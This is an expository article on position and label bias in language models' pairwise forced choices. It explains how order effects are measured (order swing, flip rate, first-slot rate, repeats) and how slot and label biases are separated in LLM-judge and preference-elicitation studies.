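# Position and Order Bias in Language Models' Pairwise Choices

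## How a language model is asked to choose between two options

A large language model is a program that takes a text prompt and produces a reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Researchers and companies often show a model two options, such as two answers to a question, two job applicants or two possible events, and ask which is better. The reply should depend on the content of the options, but often it also depends on which option comes first or which letter labels it, so the model changes its answer when the two options swap places. Any such change is an order effect. Order effects matter because developers use these choices to rank AI systems and build training data, and some researchers treat the choices as evidence of what a model values.

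The usual tool is the pairwise forced choice, a prompt that shows two options and requires the model to name one of them. A complete one can be very short:

> Which of these two outcomes would you rather have?
>
> Option A: You receive 3,000 dollars.
>
> Option B: You receive a car.
>
> Reply with one letter only, A or B.

This example is based on the template in *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which presented 23 models with pairs drawn from 500 short outcomes. The outcomes ranged from the gift of a kayak to an asteroid strike.

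"Forced" means that the model cannot call the options equal. Some prompts do allow a tie. *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) used two letters on one benchmark and added a third, for a tie, on another. Adding this letter may make little difference. In *Parallel Language Models via Variational Decoding* (2026), Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, compared pairs of text continuations and could answer C if they were about equally good. It answered C in 0.3% of calls, but 22.8% of the matches still ended in a tie because the model gave conflicting verdicts when the order was swapped.

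### Reading the answer

Before each token, the model computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. Software converts the logits into probabilities and draws one token. Temperature is the setting that controls how random the draw is: the software divides every logit by the temperature T before the conversion. If only "A" and "B" are in play, with logits z_A and z_B, the probability of answering A is

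P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(z_A − z_B)/T))

If the logit for A is 0.4 higher than the logit for B, the model answers A about 60% of the time at temperature 1 and about 69% of the time at temperature 0.5. This share approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero. A low temperature therefore turns a slight preference into a nearly unanimous result, whether the preference came from option A's content or its place in the prompt.

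One way to read the model's answer is to find the letter of the chosen option in the text it generates. Researchers usually repeat the question and count how often the model chooses each option. Mazeika and colleagues ran each prompt ten times at temperature 1. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, ran ten trials with the options in each order at temperature zero. Trials at temperature zero usually all produce the same letter, so they provide little information about how strong a preference is.

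The other way doesn't require the model to write a reply. It takes the logits of "A" and "B" where the reply would start and converts them into a probability, as *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) did. This takes little compute, since one pass through the model gives a probability rather than just the letter a single sampled reply would give. But many vendors withhold the access it requires. According to *MORABLES* (2025), OpenAI's interface gave the probabilities of GPT-4o's 20 most likely tokens, while the interfaces for Claude 3.5 and Gemini Flash 2.0 gave none.

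The two readings can also disagree, which can change how much order bias is measured. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, compared them on five small models with downloadable weights. Three of the models, all from the Qwen3 family, began their reply with something other than a verdict on 12% to 49% of pairs, depending on the model and the task. The logit reading still gives a choice in these cases, because one of the two verdict tokens still has the larger logit. Across 924 such pairs, the logit reading favoured the same slot in both orders 89.7% of the time, and that slot was almost always the first. The finished text favoured the same slot in both orders 47.5% of the time.

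For these models, then, the shortcut exaggerates the order effect. It had little effect on accuracy, which changed by less than a point in seven of ten conditions, so a researcher who checked only accuracy would probably miss the problem. The other two models almost always began their answers with a verdict, which left too few cases to test whether the result extends beyond Qwen3. *My Answer is C* (2024) similarly found more selection bias in first-token readings than in written answers to multiple-choice questions.

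### Judging answers and eliciting preferences

One of the two main uses of forced choices is model-as-judge work, in which a language model decides which of two answers is better, a job that human raters used to do. A typical prompt, printed in *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024), gives the judge a user's question and the answers of two assistants, then asks for a short explanation followed by a verdict. It also tells the judge not to let the order of the answers influence the decision. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) had already found that most of the judges it tested favoured the first position.

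A judge's verdict can often be checked. Badshah and colleagues, for instance, counted a verdict as correct only if it matched the response that humans preferred. By that standard, a judge that picks different winners in the two orders must be wrong in one of them. The check is less useful when the two answers are about equally good, and some tests use such pairs deliberately. To study position bias, a 2023 paper used two similar answers to each question, generated by calling GPT-3.5 twice.

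Preference elicitation means inferring what a model favours from many choices between outcomes, tasks or qualities. These choices usually have no correct answer. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven models both questions with a correct answer (which of two cities has more people, which of two isotopes has the longer half-life) and questions without one (which of two jokes is funnier, which of two people a runaway car should sacrifice).

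Unlike the question about cities, which census figures can settle, the question about jokes has no answer outside the model. If the model's favourite joke changes with the order, it may have had no preference, and the order broke the tie, or it may have had a preference that the order overrode. Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025), in *Fragile Preferences*, call the first case tie-breaking and the second distortion, and point out that the two are hard to tell apart when the true preference is unclear. A researcher who asks every question in only one order can't detect the effect from the data at all.

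### Slot and label

An order effect could come from an option's slot or its label. The slot is the option's place in the prompt, first or second, and the label is the identifier attached to it, such as A, B, 1 or 2. Position bias is a tendency to choose an option because of its slot, regardless of its content, and label bias is a tendency to choose one because of its label.

The usual prompt always labels the first option A and the second B, so moving the car to the first line also changes its label to A. If a model answers A in both orders, it may favour whatever comes first or it may favour the letter A, since either preference would produce the same answers.

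To distinguish position bias from label bias, a researcher has to vary position and label separately, for example by printing the line for option B above the line for option A. Each pair then needs four prompts, covering two orders and two ways of assigning the letters. In *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026), a judge tested for both biases favoured the answer shown first by 0.24 to 0.48 logits and the answer labelled A by 0.13 to 0.23. By the formula above, a bias of 0.48 logits would give the first answer a 62% chance of being chosen on an otherwise even pair at temperature 1. Chawla and colleagues guarded against label bias more simply, by assigning the identifiers at random.

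### One pair in both orders

Most studies keep the usual lettering and ask each question twice, once in each order. Showing every pair equally often in both orders is called counterbalancing. For the money and the car, two questions with one answer each allow four results:

| Result | Answer with the money first | Answer with the car first |
|---|---|---|
| The money wins twice | A | B |
| The car wins twice | B | A |
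| The first slot wins twice | A | A |
| The second slot wins twice | B | B |

A model that picks the same option in both orders has to change its letter, which is slightly counterintuitive. In the last two rows the letter stays the same, so each option wins once. Such a pair is order-locked. A lean towards the first-listed option is called primacy, and a lean towards the last-listed one is called recency.

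Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose between a sum of money and a car, presenting the options in both orders. When the sum was 3,000 dollars, it answered A both times, so its choice changed with the order. It chose the money both times at 10,000 dollars and the car both times at 1,000 dollars. Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured B on a sample of pairs where it had no firm choice. Some models favour one position far more than either of these. *OSCAR* (2026) describes a judge that chose the first response in more than 99% of its judgments on swapped pairs.

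The table also shows why asking in only one order is not enough. If the model answers A when the money is listed first, its answer fits both the first row and the third, and only its answer to the second question can show which row applies.

Asking a question once in each order can still mislead if the model's answers are sampled at random. An indifferent model that picks either slot with equal chance will, by luck, pick the same slot both times in half of all pairs, which looks like order bias. Repeated sampling in each order helps. For example, a model might pick the money in 90% of replies when the money is listed first and in 60% when it is listed second. The model favours the money in both orders, but the order still shifts the rate by 30 percentage points, which a single pair of answers could easily fail to reveal.

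### Order effects in people

People were known to show order bias long before language models existed. *A perceptual glitch in serial perception generates temporal distortions* reports that Gustav Fechner, a founder of experimental psychology, observed in 1860 that the order in which people lift two weights affects how they compare them.

The best evidence on the size of order effects comes from opinion polling. Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues (2007), in *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally*, analysed 548 experiments from Gallup telephone surveys between 1995 and 2000. In each, a random half of the respondents heard two answer choices in one order and the rest heard them reversed. On average, an option gained 2.19 percentage points when people heard it last. A statistically significant recency effect appeared in 19.2% of the experiments, and a significant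 primacy effect in only 1.8%.

A gain of 2.19 points means people chose the last-heard option about 51.1% of the time. The Phi-4 judge described earlier preferred the first-shown text 58.1% of the time, which is roughly seven times as far from an even split. The tasks differ too much for that ratio to be more than a rough guide to scale.

People also change their answers when the order stays the same. In *Deriving disability weights for the Netherlands*, respondents who saw the same pair of health states a second time made the same choice with probability 0.741 if the order was unchanged and 0.727 if it was reversed, so the reversal accounted for little of the inconsistency. A language model at any temperature above zero can also give different answers to the same prompt, and a researcher needs to know how often it does so before attributing a changed answer to the order.

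### From choices to scores

A study may collect many thousands of these choices, and it usually condenses them into one score per option. The standard device is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives option i a score θ_i and sets the probability that i beats j at

P(i beats j) = e^(θ_i) / (e^(θ_i) + e^(θ_j))

The log-odds of choosing i over j equal θ_i − θ_j. Equal scores give each option a 50% chance of being chosen, and a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring option about a 73% chance. The researcher finds the scores that best fit the observed choices.

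The basic formula contains no term for slot or label. If the researcher enters an order-locked pair as one win for each option, it pulls the two scores together just as a real tie would. If the researcher used only one order, the same pair counts as a win for whichever option that order favoured. A term for order can be added to the formula, an idea that *DIAL* (2026) traces to work from 1977. Such a term cannot correct every inconsistency. Even when they held the order fixed, Chawla and colleagues found cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, more often than any single set of scores could explain.

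## Measuring an order effect

Suppose a researcher asks a model to choose between two options, X and Y, many times in each order. Two numbers summarize the results: p1, the chance that the model chooses X when X comes first, and p2, the chance that it chooses X when X comes second. Almost every published measure of order effects combines these two numbers, but papers sometimes use the same name for different quantities.

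The simplest measure is the order swing:

order swing = p1 − p2

The swing is zero if the order makes no difference. A positive swing indicates primacy and a negative one indicates recency. The result is the same whichever option the researcher calls X.

The average of p1 and p2 gives the model's preference for X with the order balanced out, but is easy to misread without the swing. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) reported both in *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*. In one test, a model had to say whether the first of two sentences was more stereotypical than the second. Qwen3.5-9B picked the stereotypical sentence with probability 1.000 when it came first and 0.005 when it came second. The average is 0.503, which looks like indifference, but the swing is 0.995 because the model answered yes to nearly every question. It may have favoured either the first sentence or the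 word "yes", and swapping the sentences cannot show which.

The first-slot rate is the share of all answers that pick the first-listed option. For one pair, asked equally often in both orders, it is

first-slot rate = (p1 + 1 − p2) / 2 = 1/2 + (p1 − p2) / 2

A swing of 0.2 therefore gives a first-slot rate of 60%.

This only works if the researcher uses both orders. In *JEV versus LLMs*, Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026) repeated seven political-science studies with JEV, a commercial model that returns probabilities over a fixed set of answers instead of text. In one, JEV compared 347,801 pairs of European parties in a single fixed order and picked the first-listed party as the more right-wing 46.6% of the time. This isn't clear evidence of a recency bias, because the original study had ordered each pair by country and then by party name, and the parties listed first may have been slightly less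 right-wing.

### Separating order from noise

If the researcher asks about a pair once in each order, the chance that the chosen content changes is

flip rate = p1(1 − p2) + (1 − p1)p2

The first term is the chance that the model picks the first slot both times, and the second term is the chance that it picks the second slot both times.

As with the indifferent model described earlier, flips can come from chance alone. If p1 and p2 are both 0.8, the model favours X equally in either order, yet its two answers differ 32% of the time. If p1 is 0.9 and p2 is 0.7, the order does matter, but the flip rate is only slightly higher, at 34%. A researcher with only the flip rates could hardly tell these two cases apart.

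Repeats in the same order supply the missing information. Two answers to the same prompt disagree with probability 2p1(1 − p1) when X comes first and 2p2(1 − p2) when X comes second. The average of the two is

repeat disagreement = p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)

Subtracting this from the flip rate leaves the square of the swing:

flip rate − repeat disagreement

= (p1 + p2 − 2p1p2) − (p1 + p2 − p1² − p2²)

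= p1² − 2p1p2 + p2²

= (p1 − p2)²

| p1 | p2 | Order swing | First-slot rate | Flip rate | Repeat disagreement | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 50% | 32% | 32% | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 60% | 34% | 30% | 4 points |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 70% | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 1 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100 points |

Ranking models by flip rate can even put them in the wrong order. In the third and fourth rows, the model that chooses at random flips more often than the one with a substantial bias.

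The flip rate depends on the square of the swing, so small biases barely change it. A swing of 0.1 adds one percentage point to the flip rate but moves the first-slot rate by five points. The first-slot rate is therefore better for detecting a slight bias that always runs in the same direction.

The calculation assumes that the answers are independent, so each one needs a fresh conversation. The calculation requires at least two answers in each order, or four calls per pair. A random sample of pairs is enough to estimate the average repeat disagreement. If the researcher can read the model's answer probabilities, one pass in each order gives p1 and p2 without sampling noise, although the first-token problems described earlier still apply.

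Without repeats, a high flip rate is hard to interpret. In *The Assistant's Ideal Self*, Yazan (2026) asked four models which of two qualities a future update should improve. Each model saw 496 pairs once in each order, under eight versions of the question. For Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8-27B, nearly half of the decisive pairs flipped. A model that chose at random every time would produce that result, but so would a model that had firm preferences on half the pairs and always took the first option on the rest. Reporting the first-slot rate would have helped distinguish these cases, since it would be 50% in the first and 75% in the second.

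Some papers define "flip rate" differently. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran 50 trials per question in randomised order and defined the flip rate as the share of trials that went against the majority verdict. The average was 13.6%. This measure mixes noise with order effects. If verdicts are counted by content, a judge with p1 = p2 = 0.8 and a judge with p1 = 1 and p2 = 0.6 would both have a flip rate of about 20%, although only the second has an order effect.

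### What repeats have shown

Repeats are necessary even at temperature zero. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) sent each request ten times to four judges at temperature zero, all on one Google cloud platform. Between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts changed, depending on the judge. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the steadiest, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 5% to 10% of its verdicts. A 9% flip rate after swapping the order would therefore be almost entirely an order effect for Haiku, but could be mostly noise for Sonnet.

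In an earlier pilot, Ayyagari also measured the noise separately in each order. For one judge, it was 2.86% in one order and 2.89% in the other. But the two sets of answers came from models of quite different strength, so the two orders might differ more in noise when the answers are more evenly matched.

Denney and DiGiuseppe tested JEV for an order effect. In one study, JEV read pairs of survey answers about interest rates and judged which answer showed more knowledge. The researchers replayed 493 requests unchanged, and JEV picked the same winner in 98.6% of them. Swapping the order of the answers changed the winner in 8.8% of pairs, and in 8.5% of pairs in a second study, about the US debt ceiling. If the replayed requests were typical, 1.4 of the 8.8 percentage points come from JEV's inconsistency on identical requests and the other 7.4 from the order.

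The timing of the repeats may matter too. JEV's probabilities moved by an average of 0.0061 between duplicates in the same run, but by 0.0120 when replayed a median of 47 minutes later. Back-to-back repeats could therefore understate the noise in a study that runs its two orders at different times.

Flips also occur mostly on close calls. In the interest-rate study, JEV gave its chosen answer a probability below 0.5 on about a fifth of the pairs, which was possible because the prompt allowed a tie. Those pairs produced about 84% of the flips. None of the 12,103 pairs with a probability above 0.95 flipped. A flip rate therefore depends on how many close pairs the researcher includes, so comparing rates from different datasets can be misleading.

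Mozo Quesada and colleagues ran a much larger control. Their main test swapped the first two of three options in questions about social groups. The options were usually two groups and a statement that the answer is unknown. They then reran ten of their 13 model set-ups with the requests in a different sequence, which changed which requests the hardware processed together. Reshuffling the requests changed 0.52% of 1.19 million matched decisions, and changing the batch size also changed 0.52%. Swapping the options changed between 0.0% and 72.6% of choices, depending on the model and question category.

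The results for questions about socioeconomic status show how little of the instability was noise:

| Model | Changed after reseeding | Changed after swapping |
|---|---|---|
| Von 1.3 | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Clef 27B | 0.01% | 9.48% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.22% | 14.70% |
| Nimble-9B | 0.22% | 16.29% |
| Laya | 0.00% | 28.82% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 4.18% | 45.05% |

The control doesn't cover Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning switched on, which flipped on 40% to 67% of questions. It was one of the three set-ups without repeats, because it used 83% of the audit's computing time. This gap matters because the model writes thousands of tokens before it answers, so small numerical differences have more chances to change the result. The audit therefore can't establish that the flip rate is mostly an order effect, though it may well be.

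### When opposite biases cancel

A first-slot rate near 50% is weak evidence that order doesn't matter. Suppose a model always picks the first option on half of its pairs and the second on the other half. Its first-slot rate is 50%, yet the order decides every answer. Something like this could happen if a model favored the first slot when both options were good and the second when both were bad.

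JEV's results include a milder real case. Its average pull was 0.0358 towards the second slot in the interest-rate study and only 0.0030 towards the first in the debt-ceiling study. The flip rates were nearly the same, but in the debt-ceiling study the flips ran in both directions and almost cancelled out.

Averaging over all pairs shows why the flip rate and the repeats catch what the first-slot rate misses:

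average of (flip rate − repeat disagreement) = (average swing)² + variance of the swing across pairs

The first-slot rate depends only on the average swing. If some pairs show primacy and others recency, the average can be zero while the variance is large.

Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, derived an exact relation for models that always give the same answer to the same prompt. Their formula covers any number of options, and with two it becomes

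first-slot rate − 1/2 = flip rate × (first-slot share among flipped pairs − 1/2)

A first-slot rate of 53% could come from a model that flips on 6% of pairs and picks the first slot every time it does, or from one that flips on 30% of pairs and picks the first slot on 60% of those. The second model is far less reliable, even though the overall lean is the same. In a study of 41 models and 12 benchmarks, Ok and colleagues found two models with nearly the same overall unevenness, one that flipped rarely but leaned strongly and one that flipped often but leaned weakly. They recommend reporting both how often a model flips and how strongly it leans when it does.

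A first-slot rate can also differ from 50% by chance. Yagubyan counted the questions on which the first-listed answer won most trials. The share was 72% for GPT-4o-mini and 59% for GPT-4.1-mini, but there were only 29 questions. For an unbiased judge, the standard error would be about nine percentage points, so chance could easily produce a rate of 59%.

### Stability, consistency and fairness

Shi and colleagues proposed a set of measures that separates some of these problems. Repetition stability is the average share of repeats that give the most common answer. If prompt j has n_j repeats, c_j of them give the most common answer, and there are N prompts, then

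repetition stability = (1/N) × Σ (c_j / n_j)

One study ran each prompt three times at temperature 1 and required high stability before attributing a result to position rather than chance. Three repeats inflate the stability score, which is the share of repeats that give the most common answer. When a prompt has two possible answers, at least two of the three repeats must agree, so the lowest possible score is 0.67, and choosing by coin toss would average 0.75.

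Position consistency is the share of pairs on which the same option wins in both orders:

position consistency = consistent pairs / all pairs

With two options and one answer in each order, this is 1 minus the flip rate, so it has the same weakness. Random answers lower it just as an order effect does.

Preference fairness measures the direction of the bias. Let P be the number of pairs on which the judge picks the first slot both times, and R the number on which it picks the second slot both times. The raw score weights each count by its share of the inconsistent pairs:

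raw score = R × R/(P + R) − P × P/(P + R) = R − P

Shi and colleagues then rescale the score so that it runs from −1, if the judge picks the first slot every time, to +1, if it picks the second slot every time. For n pairs, this gives

preference fairness = (R − P) / n

The weights cancel out, so the measure equals the average swing with the sign reversed and contains the same information as the first-slot rate. A judge with 40 primacy pairs and 40 recency pairs out of 100 would score zero, which counts as fair on this scale, even though it changes its verdict on 80% of pairs.

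### Accuracy in one order and in both

When the questions have correct answers, researchers can also measure the effect through accuracy. Per-order accuracy is the share of answers that are correct in a given order. Both-orders accuracy is stricter, because a pair counts only if the model gets it right both times. With two options, a model that flips must be right exactly once, so

average per-order accuracy = both-orders accuracy + flip rate / 2

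The two scores have different chance levels. A coin toss is right 50% of the time in each order, but right in both only 25% of the time. The table adds three other imaginary judges:

| Judge | Average per-order accuracy | Both-orders accuracy | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Always picks the first option | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Knows 60% of answers, tosses a coin on the rest | 80% | 70% | 20% |
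| Knows 60% of answers, picks the first option on the rest | 80% | 60% | 40% |

A both-orders score of 40% is thus better than chance, although it would be poor for a single order. A score below 25% usually indicates a strong order effect, since random guessing would do better. The last two judges have the same per-order accuracy and the same knowledge, so only the stricter score distinguishes them.

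Comparing accuracy between the two orders is a weaker test. Ok and colleagues show that the two accuracies can differ by at most the flip rate, but can be equal even when many answers flip. On 460 expert judgments from the interest-rate study, JEV was 80.0% accurate in the original order and 79.8% accurate in the reverse order, even though swapping changed the winner in 8.8% of pairs across the full study.

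## What draws the choice: slot, label and the model's internal routing

Swapping two options in the usual prompt changes both the slot and the letter of each option, so the order effect could come from either. This hardly matters when measuring only the model's average preference, since counterbalancing evens out both effects, but it matters more when trying to remove the bias, because relabeling the options can help only if the labels contribute to the bias.

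### Four prompts instead of two

Take the money and the car again. The money can come first or second, and in either slot it can carry the letter A or B, which makes four prompts. A simple model of the results is

log-odds of choosing the money = d + s × slot + k × label

Here d is the preference that comes from the content. Slot is +1 if the money comes first and −1 if it comes second, and label is +1 if the money carries A and −1 if it carries B. The slot bias is s and the label bias is k. The table shows an imaginary model with d = 0.2, s = 0.5 and k = 0.3:

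| Money's slot | Money's label | Formula | Log-odds | Chance of choosing the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | d + s + k | 1.0 | 73% |
| Second | B | d − s − k | −0.6 | 35% |
| First | B | d + s − k | 0.4 | 60% |
| Second | A | d − s + k | 0.0 | 50% |

An ordinary counterbalanced study uses only the top two rows. Half the difference between them is 0.8, which equals s + k, and more data from those two prompts cannot separate s from k. With all four rows, the researcher can average the log-odds for the two prompts with the money in the first slot (0.7) and for the two with it in the second (−0.3). Half the gap between these averages is the slot bias, 0.5. The same calculation by letter gives a label bias of 0.3.

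Two biases can also cancel. If s were 0.5 and k were −0.5, the standard prompts would show no order effect, but replacing the letters with neutral symbols would reveal one.

The four prompts give four numbers for three unknowns, so one number is left over as a check. Printing option B above option A is unusual and may change how well the model reads the options. If so, the model's preference for the money will differ between the top two rows and the bottom two.

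Some studies use three prompts instead of four. *MM-SystemOneBias* (2026), a benchmark for decision models that handle images as well as text, presents each two-way choice in its original form, with only the options swapped, and with only the letters swapped. These prompts cover three of the four rows, which is enough to separate the effects of slot and label if the unusual letter order has no effect of its own.

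### The evidence for label bias

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) made the best-known attempt to separate the effects of slot and label in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*. They tested 20 models on three sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly with four or five options. Some of the biases were large. On 1,000 questions with correct answers spread evenly over the letters, Llama-30B chose A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%. Moving every correct answer to A raised its accuracy on the full test from 53.1% to 68.2%, and moving them all to D lowered it to 41.2%.

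To measure the imbalance, they took the questions whose correct answer was A and computed the share the model got right, then did the same for the other letters. The score is the standard deviation of those shares, in percentage points. They then changed the labels in several ways. The results below are for gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, on MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge, and ARC, a set of science questions:

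| Labels | Imbalance, MMLU | Accuracy, MMLU | Imbalance, ARC | Accuracy, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D in order | 5.5 | 67.2% | 3.3 | 84.3% |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 in order | 3.8 | 65.8% | 2.1 | 82.3% |
| Letters shuffled | 5.1 | 63.9% | 3.7 | 80.3% |
| No letters | 1.0 | 66.7% | 0.6 | 84.9% |

When the letters are shuffled, B might label the first option in one question and the last in another, so a model biased only by slot would no longer favour any letter. Shuffling barely changed the imbalance, but removing the letters nearly eliminated it. Zheng and colleagues concluded that label bias was the main cause. Removing the letters also reduced the imbalance in most cases when they cut the questions down to two or three options.

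The shuffling result is good evidence that gpt-3.5-turbo had a label bias. It provides little evidence about slot bias, because the score groups answers by letter, and shuffling the letters spreads any preference for the first slot evenly across them. The claim that slot matters less therefore rests on the version without letters, which also changed how the models answered. gpt-3.5-turbo had to write out the whole option instead of naming a letter. For the other models, the researchers compared the probability of each option's full text, adjusted for length. Changing how a model answers may change its slot bias, so we can't attribute the whole drop from 5.5 to 1.0 to the missing letters.

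Even taken at face value, the leftover bias varied a lot. It was marginal for Llama-13B and still pronounced for Llama-30B and Falcon-40B. For Llama-2-13B and Llama-2-70B, the imbalance on MMLU and ARC rose slightly without letters, which Zheng and colleagues read as a sign that slot and label biases had been offsetting each other. Models of different sizes from one family, trained on the same data, also favoured different letters. That counts against the simplest explanation, that some letters are just more often correct in the training text. (Their correction, PriDe, subtracts slot and label bias together and belongs with the statistical methods discussed later.)

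### The evidence for slot bias

Several 2026 experiments point the other way. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, gave models the four options from Ukrainian judicial exam questions and hid the questions themselves. With so little to go on, a model's habits show clearly. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 avoided the first option and leaned towards the last, and changing the alphabet did little to the avoidance:

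| Labels | Sonnet 4.6 picks the first slot | Sonnet 4.6 picks the last slot |
|---|---|---|
| Latin letters | 9.2% | 41.5% |
| Cyrillic letters | 9.8% | 47.7% |
| Digits | 9.0% | 31.0% |

A bias tied to the token "A" should have changed when the token did. Ovcharov calls the bias "positional first and token-dependent second". "Token-dependent" refers to the preference for the last slot, which did vary with the labels. However, all three sets of labels run in their normal order, so a model that avoids whichever label begins a sequence would also produce the same steady 9%.

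Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Overwhelmed by Choice*, gave models numbered lists of up to 160 candidates and found that the models favoured those near the top. With 160 candidates on a medical diagnosis task, Llama-3.1-8B chose from the first fifth of the list 81% of the time, although the correct answers were spread evenly. On all three tasks, the models still favoured early candidates when the researchers reversed the numbering so that the earliest had the largest numbers. This is strong evidence for slot bias in long lists, but the bias grew with the number of candidates, so it may be much weaker with two.

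In *When the Judge Acts* (2026), a Qwen model picked the best of several images for each of 300 prompts. When the images were labeled with two-character codes instead of letters, the model still picked the first image 51.8% of the time, compared with the 27.8% expected if its choices were spread evenly across positions. Label bias can hardly explain this, since the codes were unrelated to the order of the images.

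### When it depends on the model

The decision-model audit by Mozo Quesada and colleagues, described earlier for its repeats, also included a key-swap control. On the questions about rich and poor people, the researchers exchanged the letters of the two groups and left every option in its place. Comparing this with the ordinary swap gives the following shares of changed answers:

| Model | Letters exchanged, options in place | Options swapped |
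|---|---|---|
| Von 1.3 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| JEV | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Clef-flash | 3.1% | 3.2% |
| Clef 27B | 7.5% | 9.5% |
| Laya | 8.7% | 28.8% |

For the two Clef models, exchanging the letters had almost as large an effect as swapping the options, and the researchers conclude that the letters drive the models' instability. Laya's instability comes mostly from the slot, with a smaller contribution from the letters.

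That reading is probably right, but three of the four prompts don't fully confirm it. In the formula above, swapping the options shifts the log-odds by 2(s + k) and exchanging the letters shifts them by 2k. The two shifts are the same size if there is no slot bias, or if the slot bias is twice the label bias and in the opposite direction. The missing fourth prompt would distinguish these cases.

Labels that mean something can have a larger effect than letters. When the researchers replaced the letters with the words "poor", "rich" and "unknown", Laya gave the same answer as with the original letters on 77.8% of questions, compared with 91.3% when they only swapped the letters. On one question about drug use, it chose "poor people" under both letterings but switched to "rich people" when the labels were words, although the options themselves had not changed. A label such as "Response 1" or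 "preferred" may also carry a little meaning, which is a reason to avoid descriptive labels in any forced choice.

*LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, by Padolsey at the Collective Intelligence Project, reports the most direct tests of labels in two-option prompts. It compares label formats on models from early 2025, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. Across eight models, "Response B" won about 61% of the time. Small changes, such as writing "(A)" instead of "Response A", changed this rate by 5 to 10 points or more. Abstract labels such as "ID_123" reduced the bias by 4 to 7 points. If that reduction applies to the 61% figure, they removed between a third and two thirds of the excess over 50%, and the rest presumably came from the slot.

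Telling the models to ignore position did not reliably reduce the bias. When the options were labelled "(A)" and "(B)", an instruction to avoid position bias increased the preference for the second option by more than 5 points. In one set-up where answers had been split fairly evenly between A and B, a similar instruction cut the share of A answers to 26.6%.

### What would reconcile the results

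*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, reviews this dispute and says the size of the bias is well established but its direction is still disputed. Part of the disagreement comes from findings that can't settle it. For example, *GYROval* mentions a preference for "A" in 43 models that persisted when researchers randomised the order of the options. If "A" still labelled whichever option came first, a bias toward the first slot would explain that result as well as a bias toward the label.

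The experiments also changed different things. Ovcharov kept the labels in sequence, Lin and colleagues reversed them, and Zheng and colleagues removed them and also changed the form of the answer. Removing labels had its own effect in a related task. In *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, Tang, Duan and Cai (2026) asked ten models to write multiple-choice questions, and the models put the correct answer first more often when the options had no letters than when they did. Writing a question is different from answering one, but the result makes it harder to assume that any bias remaining without letters was equally strong with them.

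Like the first-slot rate, the imbalance score used by Zheng and colleagues detects a consistent lean but misses flips that go both ways. Removing the letters could therefore lower the score by making the flips less consistent in direction, without making the model less sensitive to order.

The models also differ. The 2023 study covers Llama, Vicuna, Falcon and gpt-3.5-turbo, none of them close to current systems, while the 2026 audit found opposite causes in models tested side by side. Running all four prompts on old and new models, with two options and one answer format throughout, would show how much of the disagreement is real. In a small example of such a test, the personalization judge described earlier had both biases, in the same direction, with the slot bias roughly twice the size of the label bias. Most likely, both biases exist, their sizes vary by model, and the slot bias is more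 often the larger one in recent tests.

### Why the model treats the two slots differently

A label bias can arise simply because a model gives one letter a higher probability, whatever the letter stands for. A slot bias is harder to explain, because the prompt contains the same two texts in either order. It probably stems largely from how the model processes the prompt.

Inside the model, every token has a vector, a long list of numbers that stands for the token and what the model has worked out about it. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads let a token's vector take in information from other tokens' vectors, and a further step transforms the result. In nearly all chat models the attention is causal, meaning that a token can take in information only from itself and the tokens before it. For the prompt about the money and the car, this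 has the following consequences:

1. The model computes the vectors for "3,000 dollars" from the question and the text of option A. The car comes later, so it can't affect them in any layer.
2. The model computes the vectors for "a car" from the question, option A and option B. They can therefore reflect a comparison with the money.
3. At the end of the prompt, the model computes the vector from which it predicts its answer. This vector can draw on both options, but the money's vectors still contain nothing about the car.

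If the researcher swaps the options, the model now processes the car without any information about the other option. This changes the vectors available for the final decision, even though the content is the same. That explains how an order effect can arise, but it doesn't predict whether the first or the second option will gain.

The best evidence that causal attention has large practical effects comes from a different kind of reordering. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (Ok and Lee, 2026) tested 21 models on reading-comprehension questions, with the passage either before or after the question and options. Accuracy was 69.3% with the passage first and 54.5% with it last, which is about what the models scored with no passage. The gap was only 0.02 points for models whose attention runs in both directions and 2.3 points for a mixed design.

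Ok and Lee then blocked the option tokens from attending to the passage when the passage came first, and accuracy fell to 42.5%. When the passage came last, copying in option vectors from the passage-first order raised accuracy by 6.0 points, and repeating the options after the passage raised it by 8.2. The models could still recite the options well in the passage-last order, so a failure to recall them did not explain the lower accuracy.

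These experiments moved a passage, and the two options of a forced choice are a milder case because the final token can always read both. Applying the result to order bias is an inference, though a reasonable one. (PINE and other designs covered later alter attention so that neither option has this head start.)

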